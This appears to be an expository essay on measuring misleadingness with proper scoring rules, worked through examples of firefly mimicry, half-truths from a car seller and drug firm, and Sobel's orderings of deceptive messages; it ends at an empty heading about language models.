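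Suppose a male of the genus *Photinus* is flying over a patch of grass. Half of such patches are empty, 45% contain a female of his own species who is ready to mate, and 5% contain a predator, a hungry female *Photuris*. Both kinds of female give the same flash, and nothing else does. When he sees the flash, his probabilities for an empty patch, a mate and a predator change from (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) to (0, 0.9, 0.1). In this case, the patch contains a predator. The table gives separate scores for three propositions, each treated as a yes-or-no question.

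| Proposition | Truth | Probability | Log penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is here | False | 0.5 → 0 | 0.693 → 0 | 0.25 → 0 |
| A mate is here | False | 0.45 → 0.9 | 0.598 → 2.303 | 0.2025 → 0.81 |
| A predator is here | True | 0.05 → 0.1 | 2.996 → 2.303 | 0.9025 → 0.81 |
| Total | | | 4.29 → 4.61 | 1.355 → 1.62 |

The ordinary log score for the three possibilities depends only on the true one, so the male's penalty falls from 2.996 to 2.303 and the flash has helped him. The flash has misled him according to the Brier score, which is the total of the squared errors, and also according to the total of the separate log penalties. If an investigator scored only "a mate is here", the flash would count as misleading under every strictly proper rule, because it doubled his probability for a falsehood, but it would count as helpful under every such rule if she scored only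 "a predator is here".

The two totals rise only because predators are rare. If half of all patches are empty, the Brier penalty rises when predators send less than about 23% of the flashes, and the total of the separate log penalties rises when they send less than one in seven. The results for the single propositions do not depend on how common predators are.

### Is the male misled at all?

Fallis and Lewis at first concluded that he is not misled. When the mimicry began, males still responded as though only mates gave the flash, so it misled them by making a predator seem less likely. Once the males have adapted, the flash only rules out the possibility that nobody is there, so the ratio of mates to predators stays at 9 to 1, as in an ordinary elimination.

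They admitted that the result was awkward and considered two ways to avoid it. One was to allow that a signal can mislead without making the receiver's probabilities less accurate, but then the passer-by in the shell game would count as misled when she turned over an empty cup. The other was to allow deception without misleading, which most philosophers reject. They decided that the female is sneaky but neither misleads nor deceives the male.

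*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this conclusion to an executive's remark in the book *Moral Mazes*: "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" The post accepts the calculation but argues that the mimic still exploits a signal that exists for another purpose. Mates and predators both send the flash, yet people call it a mating signal, and the probabilities alone are not enough to explain why.

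One reader objected that the post had scored the wrong belief. Suppose that one person in fifty is an evil liar. Everyone else always tells the truth, and half of them are good and half evil. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. Your credence that he is an evil liar rises from 0.02 to about 0.039, so if he is one, your log penalty across the three possibilities (good, honest but evil, and evil liar) falls from 3.912 to 3.239. But you wanted to know whether he was good or evil. Your credence that he is evil has dropped from 0.51 to 0.039, and your penalty on that question has risen from 0.673 to 3.239. His lie misled you on that question even though you had correctly allowed for liars.

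Another reader described someone searching for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. He knows that two-thirds of witnesses want to help him and the rest want to hinder him. The object is to the north, but a hostile witness tells him it is to the south. His credence in north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so his log penalty falls from 1.386 to 1.099. But his credence in south rises to 2/3, so he walks directly away from the object.

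### Merging and splitting possibilities

The questions "good or evil?" and "is a mate here?" both merge possibilities that a finer partition keeps apart. Under the log score, the effect of merging has an exact formula. Suppose an investigator sorts the possibilities into groups. Then

KL(p||q) = KL between the groups + Σ p(G) × KL within G, summed over the groups G

The first term on the right measures how wrong the receiver is about which group contains the truth. The second measures how wrong she is about the possibilities inside each group, assuming that the truth is in that group, and weights each group by its probability under the benchmark. Neither term can be negative, so merging possibilities never increases the remaining gap.

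The added gap is the difference between two remaining gaps, so it can increase or decrease. In the firefly's case, the benchmark is the truth, and one group contains both "nobody" and "predator".

| Question | Log penalty before the flash | After | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a mate here? | 0.598 | 2.303 | 1.705 |
| If not, is it nobody or a predator? | 2.398 | 0 | −2.398 |
| All three possibilities together | 2.996 | 2.303 | −0.693 |

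The flash misleads the male about whether a mate is present, but it also teaches him that if the female is not a mate, she must be a predator. Under the log score for the full partition, this lesson reduces his penalty by more than the mistake increases it. The lesson would help a male who could check the female's species from a safe distance. A male who finds out only by landing gains nothing from it, but the score still counts it in full.

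Splitting possibilities into finer ones does not change the log score's added gap if the message leaves the receiver's beliefs about the finer details unchanged. But splitting can reverse the Brier score's result, as in Park's lottery ticket example.

Merging can also raise a Brier penalty. Combining "nobody" and "mate" into "no predator" turns two moderate errors into one large one, which raises the male's penalty before the flash from 1.355 to 1.805.

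### What the flash means

A critic of the first verdict who wants to score only "a mate is here" needs a reason that does not apply equally to "the ball is under the second cup". That proposition was also false, and the passer-by in the shell game became more confident in it. If an investigator may score any false proposition alone, she can make every elimination look misleading as long as one falsehood remains, and she is then applying Skyrms's test again.

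The meaning of the signal could supply one. A flash may mean that a mate is present, whereas an overturned cup means nothing in particular. Skyrms's theory of meaning does not help, because it identifies a signal's content with the list of states that the signal leaves open. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, points out that on this theory no signal can be false. A signal's content excludes a state only if the signal has zero probability in that state, so the signal is never sent when its content is false. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm on seeing a cheetah. On Skyrms's theory the alarm means "leopard or cheetah", so the monkey has made no mistake. The mimic's flash likewise means "mate or predator", so it is true even when a predator sends it.

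Skyrms later proposed a different theory with Jeffrey Barrett, in *Propositional content in signals* (2019). In this theory, a signal gets its meaning only from situations where sender and receiver want the same thing. A *Photinus* female who is ready to mate and a male looking for her both gain if he finds her. Females of her species flash when they are receptive and not otherwise, so the flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female". The flash keeps this meaning when a predator sends it, so the predator's signal is false. In the same way, the boy who cried wolf did not change the meaning of "wolf", and would not have done so even if most cries had been false.

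Other theories reach the same result in different ways. Birch defines content as the information that the signal would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which each signal identifies a state. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao look at which consequences keep a signal in use. Skyrms and Barrett apply this second method to the flash. A female gains from the male's approach whether she is a mate or a predator, but the male gains only if she is a mate. Both gain only when she is a willing mate, so under this method that is what the flash means.

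The theories can disagree elsewhere. Skyrms and Barrett describe a game in which signal 1 covers states 1 and 2, and senders in state 3 choose between signals 2 and 3, using signal 2 slightly less often. Birch's nearest separating equilibrium could be one where senders use signal 2 in state 2, so he might have to say that signal 2 means state 2, although nobody in the actual game ever sends it in that state. Skyrms and Barrett say that it means state 3. But their theory assigns no meaning to a signal with no use in situations of common interest.

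In 2021, Fallis and Lewis reversed their verdict on the mimic, using their own account of signal content to argue that its flash does mislead the male. According to Artiga and Paternotte, Fallis and Lewis even extend the signalling framework to a stick insect by treating twigs as "degenerate senders". Artiga and Paternotte agree that any satisfactory theory must not give the mimic's flash a true either-or content.

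An investigator can combine these ideas with a scoring rule by scoring the receiver's credence in what the signal means. The male's probability for "a mate is here" goes from 0.45 to 0.9, so the flash misleads him. Turning over an empty cup does not mislead the passer-by, because no signal meant that the ball was under the second cup.

This approach depends on settling what signals mean, and Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, writes that the nature of their content is not well understood. Words have more settled meanings, but scoring only beliefs about their content would miss half-truths, which accuracy measures are useful for detecting. The drug firm's announcement means that three trials found a benefit. The doctor correctly believes this, so her credence in the content has become more accurate. Her error is about whether the drug works, and the firm never said that it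 does. For spoken and written messages, an investigator therefore also has to score beliefs about the wider subject.

### Other ways to choose

Scoring does not mathematically require a partition. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson define the Brier score for any list of propositions as the sum of the squared errors on each, so a list can include the same fact more than once. If the firefly's investigator adds "somebody is here" to her three propositions, the total squared error rises by only 0.015 after the flash. If she then adds the same claim in different words, the total falls by 0.235 after the flash, and the flash seems to have helped.

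She could try to avoid such choices by scoring every proposition built from the partition, including combinations such as "a mate or a predator is here". This doesn't change whether a message counts as misleading under the Brier score. With *n* possibilities there are 2ⁿ propositions, counting the one that is certainly true and the one that is certainly false. If the receiver's credences add up to 1, the squared errors on all these propositions total 2ⁿ⁻² times the Brier penalty for the partition. The firefly case has three possibilities, so every Brier penalty doubles. Scoring all the propositions also doubles the earlier log totals, to 8.57 before the flash and 9.21 after it, so the flash still counts as misleading by that measure, though not by the ordinary log score for the partition.

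Scoring every proposition therefore still requires choosing a partition. An investigator who includes the position of each blade of grass will score different propositions from one who includes only the fireflies. Birch notes a similar difficulty with Skyrms's theory of content, since outside simple models it can be hard to say which states are relevant.

The receiver's question is often a better guide. Someone who asks a stranger whether he is good has chosen the partition into good and evil before hearing the answer. Neither the stranger nor an investigator can then make the answer look helpful by splitting "evil" into truthful people and liars. The male firefly's question is presumably whether a mate is present, although a predator's presence also matters to him.

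Questions can be too narrow, however. If the doctor asks the drug firm whether any trials found a benefit, "three did" is a complete and true answer. Her credence on that question is now accurate, but she is still wrong about the drug. An investigator who scored only the literal question would not count the firm's answer as misleading, because the doctor did not ask about failed trials. Many messages, including advertisements, also do not answer anyone's question.

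The investigator could instead score propositions about the message's subject. The firm's announcement is about the drug, and readers will use the announcement to judge whether the drug works. This approach would catch half-truths, and it applies to messages nobody requested. But the same message can have several subjects. A press release about the drug's new packaging is about packaging, even if the firm published it to make readers think there were no safety problems. If the investigator scored only beliefs about packaging, she would miss the effect the firm wanted.

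The remaining option is to score what matters to the receiver. One reader of the post, who also described the search for the lost object, suggested weighting the firefly's probabilities by the possible gains and losses. Suppose a mate is worth 1 to the male, a predator −5 and an empty patch 0. His expected gain from approaching rises from 0.2 before the flash to 0.4 after it. Because the flash came from a predator, he would actually lose 5 by approaching, so his estimate has moved further from the truth.

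If meeting a predator would instead mean a loss of 20, the flash lowers his expected gain from −0.55 to −1.1, which is closer to the actual loss. By this measure the flash helps him, and he stays away. The dividing line is a loss of 9, where the loss from the one predator in ten flashes offsets the gain from the nine mates. By this measure, the mimic's flash is therefore misleading exactly when it makes approaching look better, which is the effect the mimic flashes to produce.

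But an expected gain is a single number, and it can be accurate even when the beliefs behind it are badly mistaken. For example, a male could overestimate both the value of a mate and the danger of a predator, and the two errors could cancel out. Receivers with different interests also need different scores. The flash helps a biologist who is counting predators, whatever it does to the male. If she started with his probabilities, her credence in a predator has doubled, and she risks nothing by walking over to look.

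These options can be combined, for instance by taking the partition from the receiver's question and adding any other propositions that affect her decision. This still leaves open how much weight each belief should have.

### Errors about how facts are connected

Scoring facts one at a time can also miss an important error, as it did for the listener who had the right credence in "hot" and in "rainy" but was wrong about which kinds of weather went together. Suppose a saver owns bonds in two firms that will both survive if the government renews a contract and both fail if it doesn't. The evidence supports a credence of 1/2 in renewal. An adviser truthfully tells the saver that the firms have different owners and work in different industries, and the saver concludes that the firms' fates are independent.

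| Outcome | Credence the evidence supports | The saver's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms fail | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only the first fails | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only the second fails | 0 | 1/4 |
| Neither fails | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Her credence that the first firm will fail is 1/2, which is exactly what the evidence supports, and so is her credence that the second will fail. An investigator who scored these two propositions separately would find no gap under any proper scoring rule. But the saver thinks she has one chance in four of losing everything, when the evidence supports one in two. Scored on the four outcomes together, her remaining gap is

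½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

If she had known about the contract before the adviser persuaded her that it didn't matter, her gap would have been zero, and the whole 0.69 would be an added gap.

The grouping formula shows that her error lies within the groups. The term between groups is zero because she has the right credence in the first firm's failure. But on the evidence, the second firm is certain to fail if the first does, and she gives it only an even chance in that case. In general, when a receiver has the right credence in each of two facts but wrongly treats them as independent, her log gap equals the mutual information between them, which is the average amount that learning one fact should teach her about the other.

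The opposite mistake is worse under the log score. If the firms' fates were independent, and a message made her certain that either both would fail or both would survive, she would give zero credence to two outcomes that each have a probability of 1/4. Her log gap would be infinite, although her credence in each firm's failure would still be right. The Brier gap for the four outcomes is 0.25 for both mistakes.

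An investigator can catch the saver's error without scoring all four outcomes by adding the proposition that the firms will either both fail or both survive. The evidence makes this certain, while the saver gives it a credence of 1/2, so the log gap on that proposition is 0.69 nats. But the investigator has to think of adding it, and checking every pair of facts is not always enough. Suppose the evidence shows that either none or two of three firms will fail, with each of the four possible outcomes equally likely. A saver who treats the three failures as independent even chances has the right credences about each firm and every pair, but is still wrong by 0.69 nats about the three together.

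Scoring all the outcomes jointly would catch every such error, but ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and no investigator could ask a saver for her credence in each. The investigator therefore has to score facts separately and add the connections between them that would change what the receiver does. If a saver is deciding whether to put all her money into two bonds, the obvious connection to add is whether both firms could fail at once.

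### The same facts in different words

A deeper difficulty is that two people can describe the same facts with different basic terms and disagree about which beliefs are more accurate. In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller found a general way to construct such disagreements. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example with two quantities, *u* and *v*, which could be the velocities of two objects. A second pair of quantities is defined by *x* = *v* − 2*u* and *y* = 2*v* − 3*u*.

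| | u | v | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second hypothesis is closer to the truth about both *u* and *v*, but the first is closer about both *x* and *y*. A message that moved a reader from the first hypothesis to the second would therefore count as helpful if we scored *u* and *v*, and as misleading if we scored *x* and *y*. The definitions give no reason to treat *u* and *v* as the real quantities and *x* and *y* as artificial. Since *u* = *y* − 2*x* and *v* = 2*y* − 3*x*, someone who started with *x* and *y* could define *u* and *v* by formulas of exactly the same form.

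Fitelson extends the problem to credences to challenge an argument by Joyce. Joyce holds that if someone's credences break the rules of probability, some other credences that follow those rules are more accurate whatever the truth is. For example, if someone has a credence of 1/2 in a proposition and 1/4 in its negation, credences of 5/8 and 3/8 would get a lower Brier penalty whether the proposition is true or false. Fitelson constructs two new quantities and translates both sets of credences into estimates of them. The estimates from the original credences are more accurate in either case.

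In *What Language Dependence Problem?*, Pedersen and Glymour reply on Joyce's behalf that the argument relies on nonlinear transformations, which they do not accept as valid here. In the example, Fitelson's first new quantity equals 9/16 if the proposition is true and 7/16 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 5/8 in the proposition should expect the quantity to be about 0.516, the average of those values weighted by her credences. But Fitelson's nonlinear translation turns her credence into an estimate of 0.75, which is higher than the quantity could be.

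Fitelson recognizes that his translation fails if estimates are expected values. But Joyce refuses to define them that way, because doing so would assume the rules of probability that he wants to justify. Fitelson therefore asks him to say what an estimate is and why it should not obey the translation. Someone measuring how misleading a message is, however, can treat estimates as expected values and reject the translation, because her benchmark and the receiver's credences are already probabilities.

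This does not help her with Miller's original example, where the translations are linear. If a reader expects *u* to be 0.1 and *v* to be 1, she must also expect *x* to be 0.8 and *y* to be 1.7. Scoring propositions separately has the same weakness. Suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy, and a forecast changes a listener's mind from certainly cold and rainy to certainly cold and dry. She goes from one error to two if we score "hot" and "rainy", but from two errors to one if we score "hot" and "hot if and only if rainy". Both pairs of propositions distinguish the same four kinds of weather, and her credence in each proposition is the sum of her credences in the kinds of weather that make it true.

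Scoring the four kinds of weather as a single partition avoids the reversal. Renaming "hot and rainy" as "hot, and hot if and only if rainy" does not change anybody's credence in it, so the log, Brier and spherical penalties stay the same. For continuous quantities, switching from *u* and *v* to *x* and *y* changes the squared distances between best estimates but not the KL divergence between complete probability distributions over both quantities.

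Even then, the choice of language could affect the benchmark. In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) argues that language dependence is a problem for any account, formal or informal, of how to draw conclusions from evidence. If he is right, two investigators who started with different vocabularies might disagree about what the full evidence supports, and scoring the whole partition would not settle their disagreement.

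The receiver's purposes can at least settle which quantities to score. If *u* and *v* are the velocities of two trains, and a signaller needs to know whether each has stopped, the second hypothesis is better for her to believe. A physicist who needed the combinations *x* and *y* for a calculation would be better off believing the first.

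## What if a message improves some beliefs and worsens others?

Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a used car that has a sound engine and faulty brakes. She gives a credence of 0.5 to the engine being sound and 0.1 to the brakes being faulty, and treats the two as independent. The seller tells her that a garage rebuilt the engine last year and that the car passed its latest inspection. Both statements are true, but he doesn't mention that the brakes began to fail after the inspection. Her credence that the engine is sound rises to 0.95, and her credence that the brakes are faulty falls to 0.01.

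Both propositions are true, so the seller has moved her closer to the truth about the engine and further from it about the brakes.

| | Absolute error | Squared error | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine is sound | 0.5 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.0025 | 0.693 → 0.051 |
| The brakes are faulty | 0.9 → 0.99 | 0.81 → 0.980 | 2.303 → 4.605 |
| Total | 1.4 → 1.04 | 1.06 → 0.983 | 2.996 → 4.656 |

The seller has improved her beliefs if we add up the absolute errors or the squared errors (the Brier penalties), but he has misled her if we add up the log penalties. She was already so wrong about the brakes that her squared error could not grow much. The change in the log penalty depends on the ratio of her new credence to her old one, and her credence in the truth fell by a factor of ten for the brakes but did not quite double for the engine.

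The difference between 0.1 and 0.01 could matter to her. If a brake check costs $50 and would save her $2,000 if the brakes are faulty, it is worth buying when her credence that they are faulty is above 0.025. She would have paid for the check before she spoke to the seller, but not afterwards.

### Adding up the penalties

A simple total lets a speaker offset a serious error with trivial facts. Suppose the seller also tells her, accurately, whether the previous owner smoked, whether the radio is original and whether anyone has repainted the doors. If her credence in each of these facts rises from 0.5 to 1, her total log penalty falls from 5.075 to 4.656. The conversation now counts as helpful even under the log score, although she is as wrong about the brakes as before.

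Philosophers have argued about whether gains and losses should cancel out like this in a person's own beliefs. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson, 2019) discusses a case that Hilary Greaves published in 2013. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − *c*/2, where *c* is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, so her credence that any given one will come out should be 0.5. If she can persuade herself that no child is there, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will.

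Her total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 if she follows the evidence, but only 1 if she ignores it. So someone who cares only about total accuracy seems to have a reason to disbelieve what she can see. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe.

One response is to rule out such trade-offs. Selim Berker holds that whether a belief leads to true beliefs about other propositions does not affect whether the belief itself is good. He calls this the separateness of propositions and compares it to objections to harming one person to benefit others.

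Joyce and Weatherson think this rules out too much. They imagine a forecaster, Bojan, who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it will not. Moving both to 0.5 would lower his average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25 whatever the weather, but it would make one of them less accurate. If no gain could make up for a loss elsewhere, he could refuse to change. They suspect that every argument for obeying the rules of probability would fail for the same reason.

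Joyce and Weatherson's own reply is that Greaves's total leaves out most of Emily's errors. One example is the proposition that the child in front of her and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If she takes the bribe, this is certain to be true, but she is certain that it is false. The eleven yes-or-no facts have 2,048 possible combinations. Her Brier penalty over all of them is 0.999 if she follows the evidence and 2 if she takes the bribe. A penalty of 2 is the worst possible, and she gets it because she puts all her credence on a single false combination. Joyce and Weatherson prove that taking the bribe also scores worse under any other proper rule that adds up penalties over every proposition she could build from the eleven facts, treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, and depends only on credences and truth values.

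They also give an example without mind-reading children. A second forecaster, Ankita, expects one storm in the week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain at all. The storm comes on Thursday. If each day is scored separately, Bojan does better, with a total squared error of 1 against Ankita's 1.125. But Ankita was right that a storm was coming, and she does better if the forecasts are scored over the three possibilities of a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday and no storm. Her penalty is still 1.125, while his is 2.

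The same correction reverses the Brier verdict on the car seller. These are the four combinations of engine and brakes:

| Engine | Brakes | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faulty (the truth) | 0.05 | 0.0095 |
| Sound | Good | 0.45 | 0.9405 |
| Unsound | Faulty | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Unsound | Good | 0.45 | 0.0495 |

Her Brier penalty on the four combinations rises from 1.31 to 1.87. The log penalty equals the earlier total because she treats the engine and brakes as independent. The seller now counts as having misled her under both rules.

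However, the Brier score gives the right result partly for the wrong reason. Suppose the seller had mentioned only the rebuilt engine and left her credence about the brakes at 0.1. Her credence in the true combination would have risen from 0.05 to 0.095, but her Brier penalty would still have risen, from 1.31 to 1.55, because most of her credence would have moved to a sound engine with good brakes. By the Brier score, then, even an honest and useful remark about the engine is misleading. The same feature of the rule is why Harry's alibi worsened the detective's score.

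Joyce and Weatherson don't claim to have ruled out every bribe. Their proof covers only people who become certain of one completely specific falsehood. Suppose Emily instead had to lower her credence in a truth from 1/2 to 1/4 to learn ten other facts, each of which she had thought as likely as not to be true. If we score her credences in all the combinations of the eleven propositions, her log penalty would fall from 7.62 to 1.39, while her Brier penalty would rise from 0.9995 to 1.125. In another of their examples, a person knows that one proposition has a 0.9 chance of being true and another has a 0.5 chance. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second will become certain, and her total expected squared error will fall from 0.34 to about 0.09. They leave open whether she should accept the trade.

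### From one's own beliefs to someone else's

Joyce and Weatherson write about what a person should believe, and only part of their argument, the point about arithmetic, applies to what a speaker does to a listener. If the buyer's credences obey the rules of probability, her errors about the engine and brakes lead to errors about combinations of the two, no matter who caused the original errors.

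The charge of irrationality does not apply to the sale. Taking the bribe seems wrong largely because Emily has to disbelieve what she sees. The buyer, by contrast, responds sensibly to what she hears, and the seller knows about the brakes throughout.

Joyce and Weatherson also limit their defence to the rule that one should have the credences that best track the truth now. They do not defend accepting an inaccurate belief today to have more accurate ones tomorrow. But a speaker can only affect a listener's accuracy by causing beliefs, and sometimes the benefit comes later. A physics teacher may tell beginners that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, because pupils who start with this picture find the correct account easier to learn. Whether the teacher has misled them on balance depends on whether an investigator scores their beliefs that afternoon or at the end of the course.

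A more important difference is that Emily cannot have the gain without the loss, because the children have tied the two together. The seller could have talked about the engine and said nothing about the inspection. That would have left the buyer with a total log penalty of 2.354, lower than the 2.996 she started with. The remark about the inspection added 2.303 to her penalty and brought no benefit. The buyer's gain on the engine therefore does little to excuse her loss on the brakes. It would do more if a single indivisible statement had produced both effects, or if she had knowingly agreed to the exchange.

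### Who sets the weights?

In an unweighted total, an error about the brakes counts the same as an equally large error about the radio. Weighting each proposition by its importance can correct this, but the choice of weights alone can then determine whether the message counts as misleading. The next table shows how the seller's message changes the buyer's weighted penalty, with the remaining weight on the engine.

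| Weight on the brakes | Change in squared error | Change in log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.206 | −0.347 |
| 50% | −0.039 | 0.830 |
| 80% | 0.087 | 1.714 |

The message counts as misleading if beliefs about the brakes get more than about 59% of the weight under squared error, or more than about 22% under the log score. A dealer who fits new brakes to every car he buys might reasonably give them 10%, and someone who will drive the car to work every day might give them 80%.

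Levinstein builds scoring rules from the decisions a person may face, and this approach also gives a principled way to weight propositions. A proposition counts for more if she is more likely to act on it and if more is at stake when she does. Whether it will rain therefore gets far more weight than whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

An investigator who uses this method needs to consider the decisions of the person who received the message, rather than her own. In Levinstein's account, Alice evaluates Bob's credences by working out how much she would lose if she acted on them while keeping her own preferences. This suits Alice if she is deciding whether to rely on Bob, but not if she is judging whether somebody has misled him. An investigator who never drives might give almost no weight to beliefs about a car's brakes, even though the buyer's safety depends on those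 brakes.

The investigator should weight the buyer's beliefs by the decisions she will actually face, or those she would expect to face if she had all the evidence. Her own opinion of what matters isn't a safe guide, because the message may have changed it. Once the seller has reassured her about the brakes, she no longer expects to make any decisions about them and would give them little weight. A regulator may set weights through a legal test. For example, the Federal Trade Commission requires a material effect, which in practice gives no weight to beliefs that make no difference to what consumers do.

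Sometimes a decision depends on a combination of facts and not on each fact separately. Levinstein points out that someone who would carry an umbrella in either rain or snow is betting on "rain or snow". If the commuter wants the car only when both the engine and the brakes are good, her decision to buy is a bet that both are. Her credence in this false claim rises from 0.45 to 0.94, so the seller has misled her by every strictly proper rule. The dealer is betting only on the engine, which is sound. If he starts with the same credences as the commuter, his credence in a sound engine rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so the same message has helped him by every such rule. If an investigator knows that the decision to buy is the only one at stake, she doesn't need to weigh the belief about the engine against the belief about the brakes.

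### Reporting more than one number

An investigator who doesn't want to choose weights can report the result for each proposition. For the seller's message, the buyer's log penalty fell by 0.642 on the engine and rose by 2.303 on the brakes. The dealer and the commuter can then apply their own priorities. When the benchmark is the truth, each change has the same sign under every strictly proper rule, so a reader who rejects the log score will still agree about which beliefs improved.

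With hundreds of propositions, a list like this is hard to use. A compromise is to add up the gains and losses separately. The three trivial facts about the car would raise the total gain from 0.642 to 2.721 but leave the total loss at 2.303, so the seller could not hide the loss by talking about the radio. However, the separate totals still do not show which of two mixed messages is worse, and a regulator with limited time may need to know that.

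### Worse on every measure

A more cautious policy is to call a message misleading only if it makes the receiver's beliefs worse on every reasonable measure. Some comparisons have the same result on every such measure. In an example from Levinstein, Alice completely trusts both Bob and Carol on some question. She knows that Carol's credence will be either 0.8 or 0.2 and Bob's either 0.6 or 0.4, so she should expect Carol to be more accurate under every strictly proper scoring rule.

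When the policy is applied to separate facts with any positive weights, it counts a message as misleading only if the message worsens at least one belief and improves none. The seller's message doesn't count because it improved her belief about the engine. Any speaker could avoid the label by adding one helpful fact, however trivial. The test is therefore a good basis for calling a message misleading, but a message that doesn't meet it may still be misleading.

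Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, connects this policy to the harm that beliefs cause. He orders beliefs by how far they are from the truth in several ways, and matches each ordering to a class of receivers. One set of beliefs is worse than another in a given ordering exactly when, in the true state, it never leads anyone in the matching class to a better result and leads some of them to a worse one.

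Let *r* be the receiver's beliefs at the baseline, with some credence in the truth, and *q* her beliefs after the message. The message is

- strongly deceptive if *r* is a mixture of *q* and certainty of the truth, so that *q* gives the truth less credence and divides the rest among the falsehoods in the same proportions as *r*
- constrained deceptive if *q* gives the truth less credence and no falsehood less, or gives the truth no credence at all
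- proportionally deceptive if *q* is a mixture of *r* and beliefs that give the truth no credence, so that the truth has lost credence and no falsehood has lost a larger share of its own
- KL-deceptive if *q* gives the truth less credence, which is the same as a higher log penalty

In his earlier article, Sobel called the proportional version simply "deceptive". From strictest to loosest, the four orderings are strong, constrained, proportional and KL. A message that is deceptive under one of them is also deceptive under every looser one. When there are only two possibilities, all four are equivalent.

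Suppose the buyer now owns the car and hears a noise. It comes from a wheel bearing, but it could have come from the exhaust or the gearbox. Before she receives a message, her credences in the bearing, the exhaust and the gearbox are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Each set of new credences in the table satisfies the ordering in its own row and in every row below it, but none of the orderings above it.

| Ordering | Credences after the message | Receivers it never helps |
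|---|---|---|
| Strong | (0.28, 0.6, 0.12) | All |
| Constrained | (0.3, 0.55, 0.15) | Those who can bet on the possible states or take a safe payoff |
| Proportional | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | Those with exactly one right action for each state |
| KL | (0.35, 0.2, 0.45) | Those who divide a stake among the states and value the winnings logarithmically |

Lowering someone's credence in the truth can help her, as the last row shows. Her credence in the bearing has fallen from 0.4 to 0.35, so the message is KL-deceptive. But her credence in the exhaust has fallen by a much larger share, from 0.5 to 0.2, so the message is not proportionally deceptive. Suppose she can afford only one repair. Repairing the right part is worth $1,000 if the cause is the bearing or the exhaust, and $500 if it is the gearbox. Before the message, repairing the exhaust looks best, with an expected value of $500 against $400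 for the bearing. Afterward, the bearing looks best, at $350 against $225 for the gearbox. The message therefore leads her to repair the bearing, which is the actual cause, instead of the exhaust.

A proportionally deceptive message cannot do this. The truth loses at least as large a share of its credence as any falsehood, so it can never become more credible than a falsehood that was previously more credible. But such a message can still help someone with a safe alternative. Suppose each correct repair is worth $1,000, and the seller offers her $450 to drop the matter. With credences of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), she turns him down, repairs the exhaust and gains nothing. After the message changes them to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), no repair is worth more than $400 on average, so she takes the $450. The constrained ordering excludes this case because her credence in the exhaust has fallen.

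Even a constrained deceptive message can help some receivers. Suppose a specialist's examination would save her $100 if the cause is the bearing, waste $300 if it is the exhaust and save $1,000 if it is the gearbox. At (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) the examination's expected value is −$10, so she declines. At (0.3, 0.55, 0.15) it is $15, so her exaggerated fear about the gearbox leads her to go ahead, which saves her $100.

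A strongly deceptive message never helps the person who receives it. Suppose that before the message she was choosing the wrong one of two actions. The falsehoods favouring that action must have outweighed the truth and any falsehoods favouring the other. The message raises the probability she gives each falsehood by the same factor and lowers the probability she gives the truth, so she still chooses the wrong action. The argument also works with an uncertain benchmark *p* instead of certainty of the truth, if harm means average harm calculated from *p*. The drug firm's announcement moved the doctor directly away from what the evidence supported, so it could not improve any decision she based on whether the drug works.

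This guarantee applies to few messages because, as Sobel notes, two sets of beliefs and the truth would rarely lie on a single line when there are three or more states. The KL ordering ranks far more pairs of beliefs, but a worse ranking guarantees harm only to receivers with logarithmic preferences. These receivers stake a share on each state equal to their credence in it, so their result depends only on their credence in the true state.

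The car seller's original message is KL-deceptive because the buyer's credence in the true combination fell from 0.05 to 0.0095. But her credence in the two combinations with an unsound engine fell by an even larger proportion, so the message is not proportionally deceptive and satisfies neither of the stricter orderings. This fits the earlier result that the message misled the commuter but helped the dealer.

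Sobel recommends choosing an ordering based on what is known about the receiver's decision. The proportional ordering rests on state-specific preferences, which suit someone choosing which product to buy. For a receiver who only has to accept or reject an offer, Sobel uses a simpler test of whether her credence that the offer is acceptable has moved in the wrong direction, as the commuter's did.

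For someone deciding how much to buy, Sobel offers a monotone ordering, which uses the natural order of the states. If the truth is the worst quality the buyer thinks possible, any shift of her credence towards higher qualities is deceptive. The two laptop advertisements, which left credences of (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) when the battery lasted only 4 hours, are equal by the KL ordering, but the second is worse by the monotone ordering. It could lead a buyer to exceed the number of laptops she would want if she knew the truth by even more than the first would. One of Sobel's examples is an advertisement claiming that children who ate Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The Federal Trade Commission accepted that the claim was not literally false but argued that it was misleading, since half the children in the study showed no increase.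 In Sobel's analysis, the advertisement harms parents by leading them to buy too much cereal.

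## What was found when the measure was applied to language models?

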